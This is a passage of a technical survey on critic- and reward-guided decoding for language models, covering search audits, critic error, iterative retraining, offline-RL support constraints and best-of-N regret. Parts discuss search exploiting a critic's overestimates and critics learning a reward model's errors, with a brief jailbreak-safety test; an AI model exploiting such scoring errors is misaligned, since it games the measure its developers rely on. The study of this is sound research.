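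An auditor who looks for the best candidate that the search missed runs into the same selection bias as the search. If 64 candidates each have a 20% chance of success and the auditor samples four completions from each, there is an 83% chance that at least one candidate succeeds three or more times. The search would then appear to have discarded a prefix with at least a 75% chance of success. The auditor can avoid this bias by picking the best candidate with one batch of completions and estimating its value with a fresh batch.

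### When beam search falls behind repeated sampling

The most detailed published audit of discarded prefixes is by Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They fine-tuned the base models Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems in five levels of difficulty). For each they trained a value model on the outcomes of 50 or 100 sampled solutions per problem, and a process reward model on the public Math-Shepherd data.

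They then compared step-level beam search with repeated sampling, in which the base model writes several independent solutions. They had both methods produce the same number of finished solutions and measured pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among them. The search generated eight candidates for every partial solution it kept, so it wrote far more text than repeated sampling.

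Search clearly beat repeated sampling when each produced one finished solution, leading by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K with the process reward model. That lead was gone by 16 solutions, and at 32 search was about five points behind. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Generating more candidates while keeping eight partial solutions did not improve search and sometimes made it worse.

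The table shows the percentage-point difference in pass@k between search and repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath on the MATH problems. For the held-out rows, Yu, Li and Wang removed all problems of the tested level from the training data.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
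| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, held out | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, held out | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With the value model, the deficit at 32 solutions grows steadily with difficulty, and holding out the level adds another six to nine points. The process reward model does worse at 32 solutions throughout, though holding out a level adds only one or two points. The researchers found that its training data was noisy and missing some labels, and they suspect this contributed to its poor results.

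To find out why searches failed, they examined runs with the value model that kept eight of 64 candidates at each step. They completed every candidate four times on GSM8K and sixteen times on MATH, and called it viable if any completion reached the right answer. They blamed a failed search on selection if at some step the search had viable candidates but kept none of them, and on generation if at some step the base model produced no viable candidate. Selection accounted for 84% to 89% of the failures on GSM8K, 77% to 80% on MATH, and 81% to 84% on the held-out levels. Selection failures were most common at steps where few candidates were viable.

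These percentages may be too high, because the search keeps eight candidates and discards 56. If every candidate at a step had the same 1% chance of success per completion, the choice among them wouldn't matter. But with sixteen completions each, the eight kept candidates would all fail every time with probability 0.99^128, or 28%, while at least one of the 56 discarded candidates would almost certainly succeed. The method would therefore record a selection failure at about 28% of such steps, or about 65% with four completions each, as on GSM8K. Candidates with a very low chance of success are probably common on problems the search failed to solve.

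Another of their experiments is less open to this objection. They drew eight candidates at random, with probabilities that depended only weakly on the critic's score, and compared them with the eight that scored highest. The random draw included a viable candidate more often, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on both held-out levels. Both methods relied on the same imperfect labels, so the labels alone are unlikely to explain the difference. The critic's ranking may not fully explain it either. The highest-scoring candidates often resemble one another, while a random draw is more varied, so it is more likely to include at least one that works.

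Candidates can also be ranked by completing each one once at random and having the critic score the finished solution. In tests, this kept a viable candidate more often than ranking by the critic's score for the prefix, by 1.7 to 6.0 points.

The study's held-out tests change the problems as well as the prefixes. A critic that has never seen a level 5 problem may misjudge even an ordinary solution to one, so a developer cannot tell from the larger deficit how much of the error comes from search moving into unusual text. The control group of unguided prefixes on the same problems would separate the two effects.

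The other limit is the measure, pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if one of 32 solutions is correct, however bad the other 31 are. It therefore mostly detects good paths that the search threw away, and is a poor test of whether search produces bad text that the critic rates highly. The researchers note that pass@k is the relevant measure when a final check can pick out the right answer, as in theorem proving. A chat assistant has no such check and returns a single answer, so the comparison at one solution is more relevant to it. Search was ahead in that comparison.

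### Separating the critic's error from a change of model

Overestimates are the more direct concern when the system returns one answer. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, divide a critic's error into two parts. Call the model that finished the prefixes for the critic's training labels the label model, and the model that finishes them in use the deployed model. Then, for any prefix,

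score − deployed value = (score − label value) + (label value − deployed value)

where each value is the chance of success when the named model finishes the text. The first bracket is the critic's own error. The second is the change in the true value when a different model takes over, which would remain even if the critic had learned its training target perfectly. If the critic scores a prefix 0.6, the label model succeeds half the time and the deployed model one time in five, the total error is 0.4. The critic is responsible for 0.1 of it and the change of model for 0.3.

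The researchers looked for each part of the error in problems that combine text with images, such as geometry diagrams. They trained a critic on most of a public data set and tested it against labels from the same source, so a change of model could not explain the errors. The errors varied but centred on zero for a familiar type of problem, and were much larger on Geometry3K, a set the researchers had kept out of training.

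A weaker model of two billion parameters then finished each prefix sixteen times, and a language model compared the endings with the known answers. The critic's scores were now too high on average, even on a familiar problem set, and the bias was greater on an unfamiliar one. The result on the unfamiliar set doesn't show how much of the bias came from the problems and how much from the weaker finishing model, because both changed together. Separating the two effects would require both finishing models to complete the same prefixes.

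In their main test, they took 1,000 prefixes from each of four benchmarks and finished each one sixteen times with InternVL3-8B. An ordinary process reward model had an average Brier score of 0.209, a typical error of about 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Overestimates contributed 0.195, or 93%. When Qwen3-VL-8B wrote and finished the solutions instead, overestimates contributed 89%. Chance in sixteen completions can add at most 0.016 to the Brier score, so it explains little of the error. These totals combine both parts of the error because older InternVL2.5 models had supplied the critic's training labels.

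The study took its prefixes from ordinary answers, so it does not measure how much error search adds. The division of the error still applies to guided decoding, but the second part will often have the opposite sign. Qiao and colleagues studied a deployed model weaker than the label model, which makes the scores too high. If guidance works, the guided system is stronger than the base model that supplied the labels, which makes the scores too low. A developer who finds scores that are 0.1 too high for the guided system may therefore have a critic whose own error is considerably larger, because the benefit of guidance offsets part of it.

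To reduce overestimates, Qiao and colleagues give the critic 20 output heads that each produce a score. A small extra network predicts which heads will be accurate for the prefix and gives them more weight, and a further step shifts weight towards the lower scores. At their setting, if two heads with equal weight before this shift give 0.9 and 0.5, the combined score is almost exactly 0.5. The positive Brier score fell from 0.195 to 0.148, and accuracy when choosing among sixteen complete answers rose from 55.0% to 56.5%. They did not test the method inside a stepwise search, and they set the strength of the correction by hand. Because the correction can only lower scores, it would worsen any underestimates that come from a stronger finishing model.

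### Signs of failure in a running system

An operator cannot repeat a full audit every day, but some signs of trouble are easy to monitor. The clearest sign is that the critic's scores rise with more candidates while the results of the final check do not improve. When Cinquin and colleagues raised the number of candidates per step from six to 20, average accuracy over 23 sets of mathematics problems went from 71.6% to 71.2%. Eight independent attempts by the base model included a correct answer on 79.8% of the problems, so the model was capable of more.

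Joo and Klabjan (2026) show in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* that the benefit of extra candidates depends largely on how often the base model proposes a viable step. Where viable steps are rare, most of the extra candidates are bad steps that the critic might overrate, so widening the search is riskiest on the hardest problems.

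Another warning sign is that stepwise search does no better than using the same critic to choose once among complete answers. With a small Qwen model and a budget of 16, Joo and Klabjan found that beam search solved 72.4% of MATH500 problems, while choosing among complete answers solved 75.2%. With a different base model and a budget of 64, beam search was slightly ahead, 66.4% to 65.8%. The result depends on the combination of models, so operators should run the comparison on their own system.

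An operator can test the critic's consistency from the search log, without generating completions. The test compares the score of each kept prefix with the average score of all the candidates the base model proposes next, including those the search later discards. For a consistent value model, the two should match on average. If kept prefixes average 0.73 and their successors 0.55, the critic probably overrated the prefixes when the search chose them. The test misses overestimates that persist from one step to the next, and it does not apply to a process reward model that only judges whether steps are correct.

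A change in the form of the answers can also be a sign of critic error. Cinquin and colleagues found that tree search generated more text in total than best-of-N, but its final solutions had fewer steps and tokens. An unexplained drop in length is a reason to read some of the solutions, though shorter ones are not necessarily worse.

Some operators can also score the same prefix several times while randomly switching off parts of the critic's network. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from beam search in which the critic scored a step with a calculation error at 0.85 and a correct step at 0.76. Under repeated scoring, the standard deviation was about 0.18 for the wrong step and 0.03 for the correct one. In the same paper, scores also varied more on text from language models unlike those that produced the critic's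 training data. A rise in this variation during normal use suggests that the search has reached text unfamiliar to the critic.

Adding random noise to the scores tests how much the search depends on small differences between them. Joo and Klabjan did this on 100 problems from MATH500. Heavy noise reduced the accuracy of ordinary beam search by a relative 17%, while the lightest noise improved it by about two problems, which may be chance. If heavy noise hardly changes a system's results, its critic is contributing little.

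Most of these signs indicate overestimates. To catch underestimates, the operator can let the system finish a small random share of the prefixes it would normally discard. If these completions pass the final check about as often as completions of the kept prefixes, the search is spending compute on a ranking that does not improve its results.

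## Retraining the critic on the prefixes search visits

If the critic's scores are wrong on prefixes missing from its training data, the most direct remedy is to collect such prefixes, label them and retrain the critic. One round may not be enough, because a new critic leads search to new prefixes. Before retraining, a developer should rule out the simpler mistake of steering search with a model that never learned to score unfinished text.

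### Reward models trained only on finished answers

Reward models for chat usually learn from people's choices through the Bradley–Terry loss. It sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Some guided-decoding systems, such as ARGS, use a reward model trained this way directly as the critic. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the model's scores for prefixes, or unfinished answers, can be arbitrary, because the loss contains only the scores of finished answers. A model could even give every prefix a score of zero, and it would then have no influence on the text until the last token.

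The theorem describes what the loss allows, and a trained network may do better. In Rashid and colleagues' experiments on summarising Reddit posts, ARGS reached an average reward of 1.57, compared with −0.11 for the base model and 0.32 for a critic trained on base-model completions.

Their own repair reached 2.36. It cuts both answers of a pair at the same length and trains the model to score the beginning of the preferred answer higher. This assumes that the preferred answer also has the better beginning, although a rejected answer may start well. With unlimited data, the scores of two prefixes would reflect how often answers that begin with one are preferred to answers that begin with the other. On a dialogue task, the repair scored higher than ARGS, but the difference was within the margin of error.

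Scores learned this way depend on which answers happen to be in the data. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two prefixes, P and Q. The best answer and two poor ones begin with P. A decent answer begins with Q, and it loses to the best answer but beats the two poor ones. P therefore wins only one of three comparisons, and the model scores it below Q. Averages over base-model completions can mislead in the same way. If the base model continues P to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability and always continues Q to a reward of 4, an exact critic gives P a value of 0 and Q a value of 4.

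The 2025 paper proposes scoring a prefix by its best completion, which gives P a value of 6. Training the critic to make each prefix's score equal the highest score among its possible next tokens avoids a search through all completions. A single call to the critic scores every next token, so generation took 5 minutes on the summarisation test, compared with about 30 for ARGS and the earlier repair. The average reward was 2.05, compared with 1.56 for the earlier repair.

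A value of 6 for P is right only if the system can later avoid the continuation worth −6. If it cannot tell the two continuations apart, choosing P yields 0 on average, and Q would have been better. Taking the highest score also introduces the selection bias described earlier, and training passes that bias back to earlier prefixes. The Llama model in this test has more than 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so the bias could exceed four standard deviations of the critic's error. The proof that the method prefers the right prefixes assumes unlimited data, which would remove that error.

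### Iterative Value Refinement

Both repairs learn from a fixed set of answers. Iterative Value Refinement, the method Liu and colleagues propose in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, collects new ones. Each round has three steps:

1. Generate four answers to every training prompt. In the first round the base model writes them alone. In later rounds the current critic guides it by reweighting the 20 most probable tokens.
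2. Score each finished answer with a reward model.
3. Train the critic on the scored answers by the standard method.

The second round adds prefixes that guided decoding visits. It also changes what the critic estimates, because the guided system now finishes the text. For the half-written solution described earlier, the average label would rise from 0.2 in the first round towards 0.7 in the second.

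The paper's formula steers the original base model with the newest critic, but its algorithm listing replaces the base model with the guided system after each round, so a developer copying the method has to choose between them. If successive critics give similar scores, following the listing applies the guidance twice in the second round, which has about the same effect as halving β.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using critics with 1 billion. The table shows the average reward on two tasks with blockwise beam search. FUDGE and VAS both train the critic on base-model answers, and VAS also makes the scores of successive prefixes agree.

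| Critic | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| FUDGE | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| VAS | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| Iterative Value Refinement, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| Iterative Value Refinement, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The second round raised the reward by 0.3 in dialogue but by only 0.05 for summaries, where the first round had already gained 1.05 over the base model. A third round brought the dialogue reward to 3.15. More base-model text would probably have helped less than the second round did, since going from four to five answers per prompt brought only a small improvement. Liu and colleagues did not test eight answers per prompt, which would match the amount of text in two rounds.

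The reward model that measured these gains also supplied the training labels, so the critic may partly have learned to exploit the reward model's errors. As a separate check, GPT-4 compared each method's dialogue answers with the base model's. It preferred the two-round system's answers 77.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for VAS and 72.5% for DPO, a method that fine-tunes the language model itself. This comparison leaves out the one-round critic, so it does not isolate the effect of retraining. On a third task, following instructions, GPT-4 was the judge throughout, and the two-round critic had the highest win rate, 26.0%.

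Liu and colleagues infer from the higher rewards that the critic has become more accurate on the prefixes search visits. They did not measure its error on those prefixes, which would require an audit like the one described above.

### Retraining with a proof checker

In theorem proving, a proof checker can supply the labels. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) trained language models to repair failed Lean proofs using Lean's error messages. Their search builds a tree with the problem at its root and an attempted proof at every other node. The system can write a new proof from the root or repair a failed one. The critic learns from comparisons between nodes. On a path that led to a verified proof, later nodes should score higher than earlier ones, and the root should score higher than failed proofs outside such paths.

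The first critic learns from a random tree search. Each critic then guides a search that supplies more comparisons for the next one. The search samples nodes with probability proportional to exp(score), so a node with a low score can still be tried again.

With a prover of 32 billion parameters and 256 attempts per problem, search with the critic solved 110 of 660 university competition problems, and random search solved 104. With 64 attempts, both solved 63. On a set of olympiad problems, the critic raised the success rate from 30.3% to 34.4%. Li and colleagues give no results for individual rounds, so it is unknown how much of these gains came from retraining the critic. Retraining the prover on its own successful repairs had a larger effect, raising the number of competition problems solved from 47 to 63 with random search and 64 attempts.

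Lean makes the positive labels certain, but the negative labels depend on the search budget. A failed proof may have been one repair away from success when the attempts ran out, but the critic learns to score it below the root anyway. Li and colleagues say it is unclear how well their approach would transfer to tasks with weaker or noisier checks.

### What a frozen critic costs

The alternative is to keep the critic frozen while the language model changes. APIVIS, described in *Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), does this over 100 training steps. For each problem, the model writes three answers alone and three with search, then learns from all six. The critic is the 1.5-billion-parameter model from *Value-Guided Search*. It learned from text generated by DeepSeek models, but APIVIS trains Qwen3 models.

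Search still helped. During training, the 4-billion-parameter model's answers were correct 35.1% of the time with search and 29.7% of the time when it answered directly. After training, the model averaged 40.0% on four mathematics benchmarks without search, compared with 36.8% for a model trained only on direct answers.

By the end of training, however, there was little evidence that the critic could rank this model's candidates. On 35 held-out problems, the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the outcomes was 0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.37. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate brought no gain on average. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.24, and the interval excluded zero. The researchers acknowledge that a frozen critic's values can become stale. But they don't report the same test at the start of training, so the critic may have ranked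 Qwen3's text poorly all along.

They also prove that search lowers the expected reward by at most 2Kε, where K is the number of searched steps and ε is the critic's largest error on the candidates. They used ten searched steps, so an ε of only 0.05 raises this bound to 1, the whole range of the reward.

### Learning from the learner's own states

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert, met the same problem earlier. A driving program trained only on an expert's trips has no examples of recovering from the edge of the road, because the expert never drifts there. Cheng and Boots analyse two remedies in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018). With DAgger, the learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in the same states, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. AggreVaTe instead records how badly each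 of the learner's actions would turn out if the expert took over afterwards.

The equivalent of AggreVaTe for guided decoding is to let search choose the prefixes and have the base model complete them. The base model can serve as the expert because, as Cheng and Boots note, the expert can be any policy, including the one the learner starts from. Iterative Value Refinement differs in that the guided system also completes the prefixes.

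When the base model completes the prefixes, each prefix's true value stays the same from round to round, and only the set of prefixes changes. The exact sampling rule needs only these values, because W is an average over base-model completions. Zhou and colleagues train their critic on such completions and prove that their method converges to the optimal policy under mild assumptions. If the guided system completes the prefixes instead, the labels change with every new critic.

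### Whether the rounds settle down

Even with a fixed expert, repeated retraining can make a policy worse. The usual guarantee for AggreVaTe covers the best policy found in any round, but Cheng and Boots show that the last one can be far worse. In their example, a policy picks a number x and uses it for two actions in a row. The first action moves the state to θ times x, and the cost is the squared difference between this state and the second action. The cost is zero when x = 0, but AggreVaTe sets x to the average of the states reached in earlier rounds. With θ = 10 and a start at x = 1, the next values of x are 10, 55 and 220. With θ below 1, the values shrink towards zero.

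Rounds of retraining generally settle if a change of policy only weakly shifts which states are visited. If the shift is stronger, a penalty on the policy can restore stability. In guided decoding, a larger β should have a similar effect, since it makes the text less sensitive to the scores. Beam search is riskier because a tiny change in two candidates' scores can decide which one survives. The dialogue rewards of 2.8, 3.1 and 3.15 suggest that Iterative Value Refinement was settling, but three rounds are too few to be sure.

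Keeping the data from earlier rounds also helps. Suppose the critic overrates ten kinds of bad step. Search exploits the most overrated kind, retraining corrects it, and search moves on to the next. This might end after about ten rounds if the developers keep all the data. If they train only on the latest text, the critic can forget the first correction, and search may exploit the first mistake again.

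Retraining works best against overestimates, because search favors the prefixes that the critic overrates. In the 100-token construction described earlier, the guided system's own answers would show that texts beginning with 0 are worth little. A critic retrained on those answers would steer the system back to texts beginning with 1, and the average reward would recover from 0.39 to about 0.50. In the 40-token construction, where the critic underrates the one good answer, a thousand new answers from the search would almost certainly all be poor, so the new critic would be no better than the old one.

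Underestimates in ordinary text are easier to correct, as long as the developers also finish and label a random sample of discarded prefixes each round.

### Who labels the new prefixes

New prefixes are useful only if their labels are right. For math problems with known answers, a program can check the final answer of any solution, however unusual, though it may accept a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. Labels for helpfulness or harm usually come from a reward model trained on ordinary answers, so the text that search produces can be as far from the reward model's training data as from the critic's.

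Retraining then teaches the critic to reproduce the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the reward model overrates long, confident explanations by 0.3. The first critic may have been trained on few of them, but once search starts to produce them, the next critic learns their inflated scores and search produces more. The measured difference between critic and reward model shrinks while the answers get worse. One sample answer from the two-round dialogue system includes the false claim that sharks "can't easily go extinct" because of their soft skeletons. A reward model trained on people's preferences may well miss such an error, though a single answer does not establish a trend.

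Liu and colleagues also tested guidance against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The classifier LlamaGuard-2 judged whether the answers were safe. A critic trained on the answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised that model's share of safe answers from 92.9% to 96.1%, and a critic trained on the answers of an "uncensored" version raised it to 97.5%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the uncensored model's answers were more varied, and those answers may also have given the critic more examples of harm to learn from. The test had only 200 prompts, so the difference between the two critics is about three answers. Any kind of harm that LlamaGuard-2 fails to recognise in guided text would count as safe.

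People can label some guided answers directly, but rarely all of them. With 10,000 training prompts, as in the instruction-following test, one round produces 40,000 answers. A few hundred human judgments are enough to check whether the reward model is much less accurate on guided answers than on ordinary ones. If it is, the developers should retrain the reward model before the critic.

### When to pay for another round

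Another round of retraining makes sense if the audit finds that the critic overrates kept prefixes clearly more than selection alone would explain, or that its choices among candidates are barely better than random. For this purpose, Liu, Wu and colleagues suggest monitoring how well the critic ranks candidates. With their 35 problems, the correlation had a margin of error of about 0.22, and reducing that margin to 0.1 would take about 170 problems. A new base model does not always require a new critic. In Iterative Value Refinement, a critic trained on a 3-billion-parameter model's answers raised the reward by 11.8 points for that model, 11.5 for a 1-billion-parameter model and 12.8 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

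Whether a round of retraining is worthwhile depends on how often the system will run. Suppose a new critic achieves the same accuracy with four candidates per step instead of eight. Each query then saves about four answers' worth of text, so about 10,000 queries offset the generation of 40,000 training answers. Offsetting the training and labelling as well would take more queries.

After each round, developers should compare all the critics trained so far on held-out problems, using a final check or human judges, and deploy the best one even if it is not the newest. They should stop retraining when spending the same money on more candidates would improve the results more. If nobody can label the guided text reliably, limiting how far search may go is safer than retraining on doubtful labels.

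## Limiting how far search may move from the base model

A support constraint limits search to continuations that are reasonably likely under the base model or the training data. This keeps search away from the text where the critic's errors are probably worst, though it does not correct those errors. These constraints come from offline reinforcement learning, and most have a close equivalent in decoding.

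### Batch-constrained Q-learning

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms learn a function Q(state, action), which estimates the total reward that follows an action. They update each estimate using the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. If the data contain nothing like one of those actions, its estimate is little more than a guess, and taking the highest estimate tends to select guesses that are too high. The updates then carry the error back to earlier states. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error.

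In one of their experiments, two agents learned to control a simulated hopping robot, using the same algorithm and the same data. One agent chose the actions, and the other learned only from the recorded data. The second did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the data came from a trained expert, and the learner soon abandoned the expert's actions for others whose value it overestimated.

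Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the recorded data. It samples n proposals, adjusts each one slightly and takes the one with the highest Q-value. With n = 1 and no adjustment, BCQ imitates the recorded data. As n and the permitted adjustment grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning. BCQ was the only algorithm in the comparison that matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task.

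The paper also has a theorem for environments where each action has only one possible result, as in text generation. If a policy uses only state-action pairs that appear in the recorded data, its value can be learned without error, and the best such policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data. This guarantee is of little use for text, because a system limited to recorded pairs could only repeat complete answers from its training data. In a maze, a learner can join the start of one recorded route to the end of another where they cross, but once two texts differ, they never reach the same prefix again, because a prefix contains its whole history. A useful constraint for text has to allow continuations that resemble the data without appearing in it.

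### Implicit Q-learning and its language version

If a constraint allows actions that resemble the data but don't appear in it, some of the value estimates are still extrapolations. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid this during training by using only recorded actions. To estimate the value of the best action in a state, they fit a number called an expectile to the Q values of the recorded actions, using a squared error that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The parameter τ controls this imbalance. At τ = 0.5 the expectile is the ordinary average, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the highest of those Q values.

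Suppose one in five possible next steps always leads to success and the other four always lead to failure. The average value is 0.2, but the expectile is 0.69 for τ = 0.9 and 0.96 for τ = 0.99. With a high τ, the critic therefore estimates the value of a prefix for a system that chooses its next steps well, rather than for the base model.

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to text in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. Their system raises or lowers each token's log-probability in proportion to its estimated advantage. Training uses only tokens from the data, but decoding applies the critic to the whole vocabulary. They warn that this can work poorly, because a language model gives even absurd tokens a small probability, and the critic's scores for those tokens may be wrong.

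The exponential in the sampling rule magnifies such errors. With β = 0.05, overrating a token by 0.8 multiplies its weight by exp(16), or about nine million. If its base probability is one in a million and the other tokens have an advantage of zero, the system will pick it about 90% of the time.

Snell and colleagues found that two kinds of remedy often work. One is to make unlikely tokens rarer, either by lowering the sampling temperature or by top-p filtering, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of p. The other is to lower the scores of unseen tokens during training, which they preferred because it needed less tuning.

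### The same limits in decoding

Blockwise best-of-K and step-level beam search already resemble BCQ, because the base model proposes the candidates and the critic only chooses among them. K corresponds to BCQ's n, so capping the number of candidates is itself a support constraint. A continuation with a probability of one in a million appears among 64 candidates about six times in 100,000, however highly the critic would score it.

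Token reweighting needs an explicit cutoff. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of BCQ for a fixed list of actions, which carries over directly to tokens. It discards every action whose probability is less than a set fraction of the most likely action's. With a fraction of 0.1, the system keeps tokens with a probability of at least 6% when the top token has 60%, and at least 0.5% when the top token has 5%. The cutoff is therefore strict where the base model is confident and looser where many continuations are plausible, whereas FUDGE's limit is fixed at 200 tokens. On Atari games, this version of BCQ, trained on 10 million recorded steps, beat every other algorithm in the test. Several of the others did worse than the policy that had collected the data.

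A KL penalty, like the one β controls in the sampling rule, allows any text the base model could write but penalizes large departures from that model.

### Small departures add up

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explains that KL divergence adds up from token to token. A limit at each step therefore only weakly limits the divergence of the whole text. Suppose the base model gives each of two tokens a 50% probability, and guidance changes this to 65% and 35%. The divergence at that step is only 0.046 nats, and a reader would hardly notice the change in any one sentence. If the same change happens at each of 1,000 tokens, the total is 46 nats.

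*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports figures for a working system that balances several rewards and chooses among K candidates for each block of 16 tokens. The table shows the upper bound on divergence from the base model over a whole answer, alongside the worst-case reward.

| Candidates per block | KL divergence at most (nats) | Worst-case reward |
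|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 18.1 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 27.7 | 1.27 |

When the number of candidates rises from two to 16, the bound grows almost tenfold while the reward less than doubles. The real divergence may be much smaller than the bound. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely answers, where the divergence can never exceed 0.69 nats, although the bound grows without limit as candidates are added. Blocks of text have far more than two possible versions, so the bound is probably closer to the real divergence for them.

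Token cutoffs only weakly limit a whole text, for a related reason. Suppose that at every step the base model gives 90% to one token and 2% to each of five others, and the cutoff keeps all six. In a 100-token text, the base model would choose a less likely token about ten times. The cutoff also permits 100 less likely tokens in a row, which the base model would produce with a probability of 10^−100.

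Making fewer choices limits the total shift more directly. With K unchanged, doubling the block length halves the number of choices and therefore the bound on the total shift. The critic then has fewer chances to reject a bad start, and each rejection discards more text.

### Likely text can still be unfamiliar or harmful

Even a continuation that the base model writes fairly often may be missing from the critic's training data. If the developers sampled 50 solutions to a problem, an approach that the base model takes 1% of the time has a 61% chance of being absent from that problem's data. A search that draws 64 first steps has a 47% chance of proposing it at least once. The mismatch between the search's proposals and the critic's training data is larger when the critic learned from different prompts or from another model's text, as in APIVIS, where a critic trained on DeepSeek answers steered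 Qwen3. The constraint then keeps search close to the base model rather than to the critic's training data. In that case, a model of the critic's training text is a better reference, as in BCQ.

The base model's likely answers may also be harmful, and Beirami and colleagues list breaches of safety rules among the faults alignment should remove. Suppose the base model gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 50, and the reward model rates that advice highest. A system that always gave it would be only 3.9 nats (the logarithm of 50) from the base model. Choosing the best of 128 complete answers would produce it 92% of the time, within a similar KL bound. A support constraint can keep the system from producing new kinds of bad answers, but it does little about those the base model already gives.

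### Good continuations outside the limit

A constraint also excludes good continuations that are unusual. In *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Yan and Zhao (2025) criticise earlier methods for discouraging all unfamiliar actions alike. Their method predicts the state that an unfamiliar action leads to and compares its value with the values of states reached by 25 actions like those in the data. If the value is above a chosen quantile of the 25, the method raises its value estimate for the unfamiliar action, and otherwise lowers it. The method achieved the best results on almost all tasks in D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline reinforcement learning.

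The idea is harder to apply to text. For a robot, an unfamiliar movement may lead to a familiar position, whose value the learner can estimate reliably. An unfamiliar token always becomes part of the prefix, so the critic has to score an unfamiliar prefix. If the critic overestimates that prefix's value, the token passes the comparison because of the error.

How much a limit hurts the results therefore depends on the task. In ordinary conversation, the base model usually offers several acceptable continuations, so a tight limit does little harm. A hard proof may depend on a step that the base model proposes once in 10,000 attempts, so a looser limit makes more sense if a proof checker will examine the result.

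### Best-of-N has a best N

The theory is strongest for systems that choose only once, among complete answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They measure a method by its regret, which is how far its expected true reward falls short of that of a chosen target policy. The regret depends on ε, the reward model's root mean squared error on base-model answers, and on C, the coverage coefficient. C is the average ratio of an answer's probability under the target policy to its probability under the base model, taken over answers sampled from the target policy. Rohatgi and colleagues use the largest ratio instead of the average.

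For right-or-wrong tasks, the target can be the base model's distribution restricted to correct answers. If the base model is right with probability p, each correct answer is 1/p times as probable under the target as it is under the base model, so C = 1/p. For a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time, C is 100.

Huang and colleagues prove that no method that relies on the base model and the reward model can guarantee a regret below ¼ × ε × √C, however many answers it samples. This is because, as with critics, the average error can be small even when the error on rare answers is large. If the reward model is wrong by 0.5 on 1% of the base model's answers and exact on the rest, ε is only 0.05. When that 1% contains all the good answers, the reward model may not help find them, and ε × √C is 0.5.

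For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, Huang and colleagues bound the regret of best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N answers, by

C / N + ε × √N

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an overrated answer. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 1.03 for N = 10, 0.20 for N = 100, 0.33 for N = 1,000 and 1.00 for N = 10,000. It is lowest, at 0.19, when N is about 160.

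Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the regret does rise in proportion to ε × √N, so the growth is not merely a weakness of the proof. They also show that even the best N can leave a regret proportional to ε^(2/3), while the lower bound is proportional to ε. Reducing the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 would lower that bound by the same factor, but might reduce the regret of best-of-N by a factor of only 100. The difficulty is that N determines both how many good answers the system finds and how heavily it relies on the reward model. If the largest ratio of target to base probability is also small, a well-chosen N comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate.

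### A chi-squared penalty in place of a cap on N

InferenceTimePessimism, the algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, separates the two jobs. N now sets only the amount of computation, and a second setting, β, controls how far the output may move from the base model. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample N answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over these answers equals 1. This quantity is each answer's weight.
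3. Draw answers again, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

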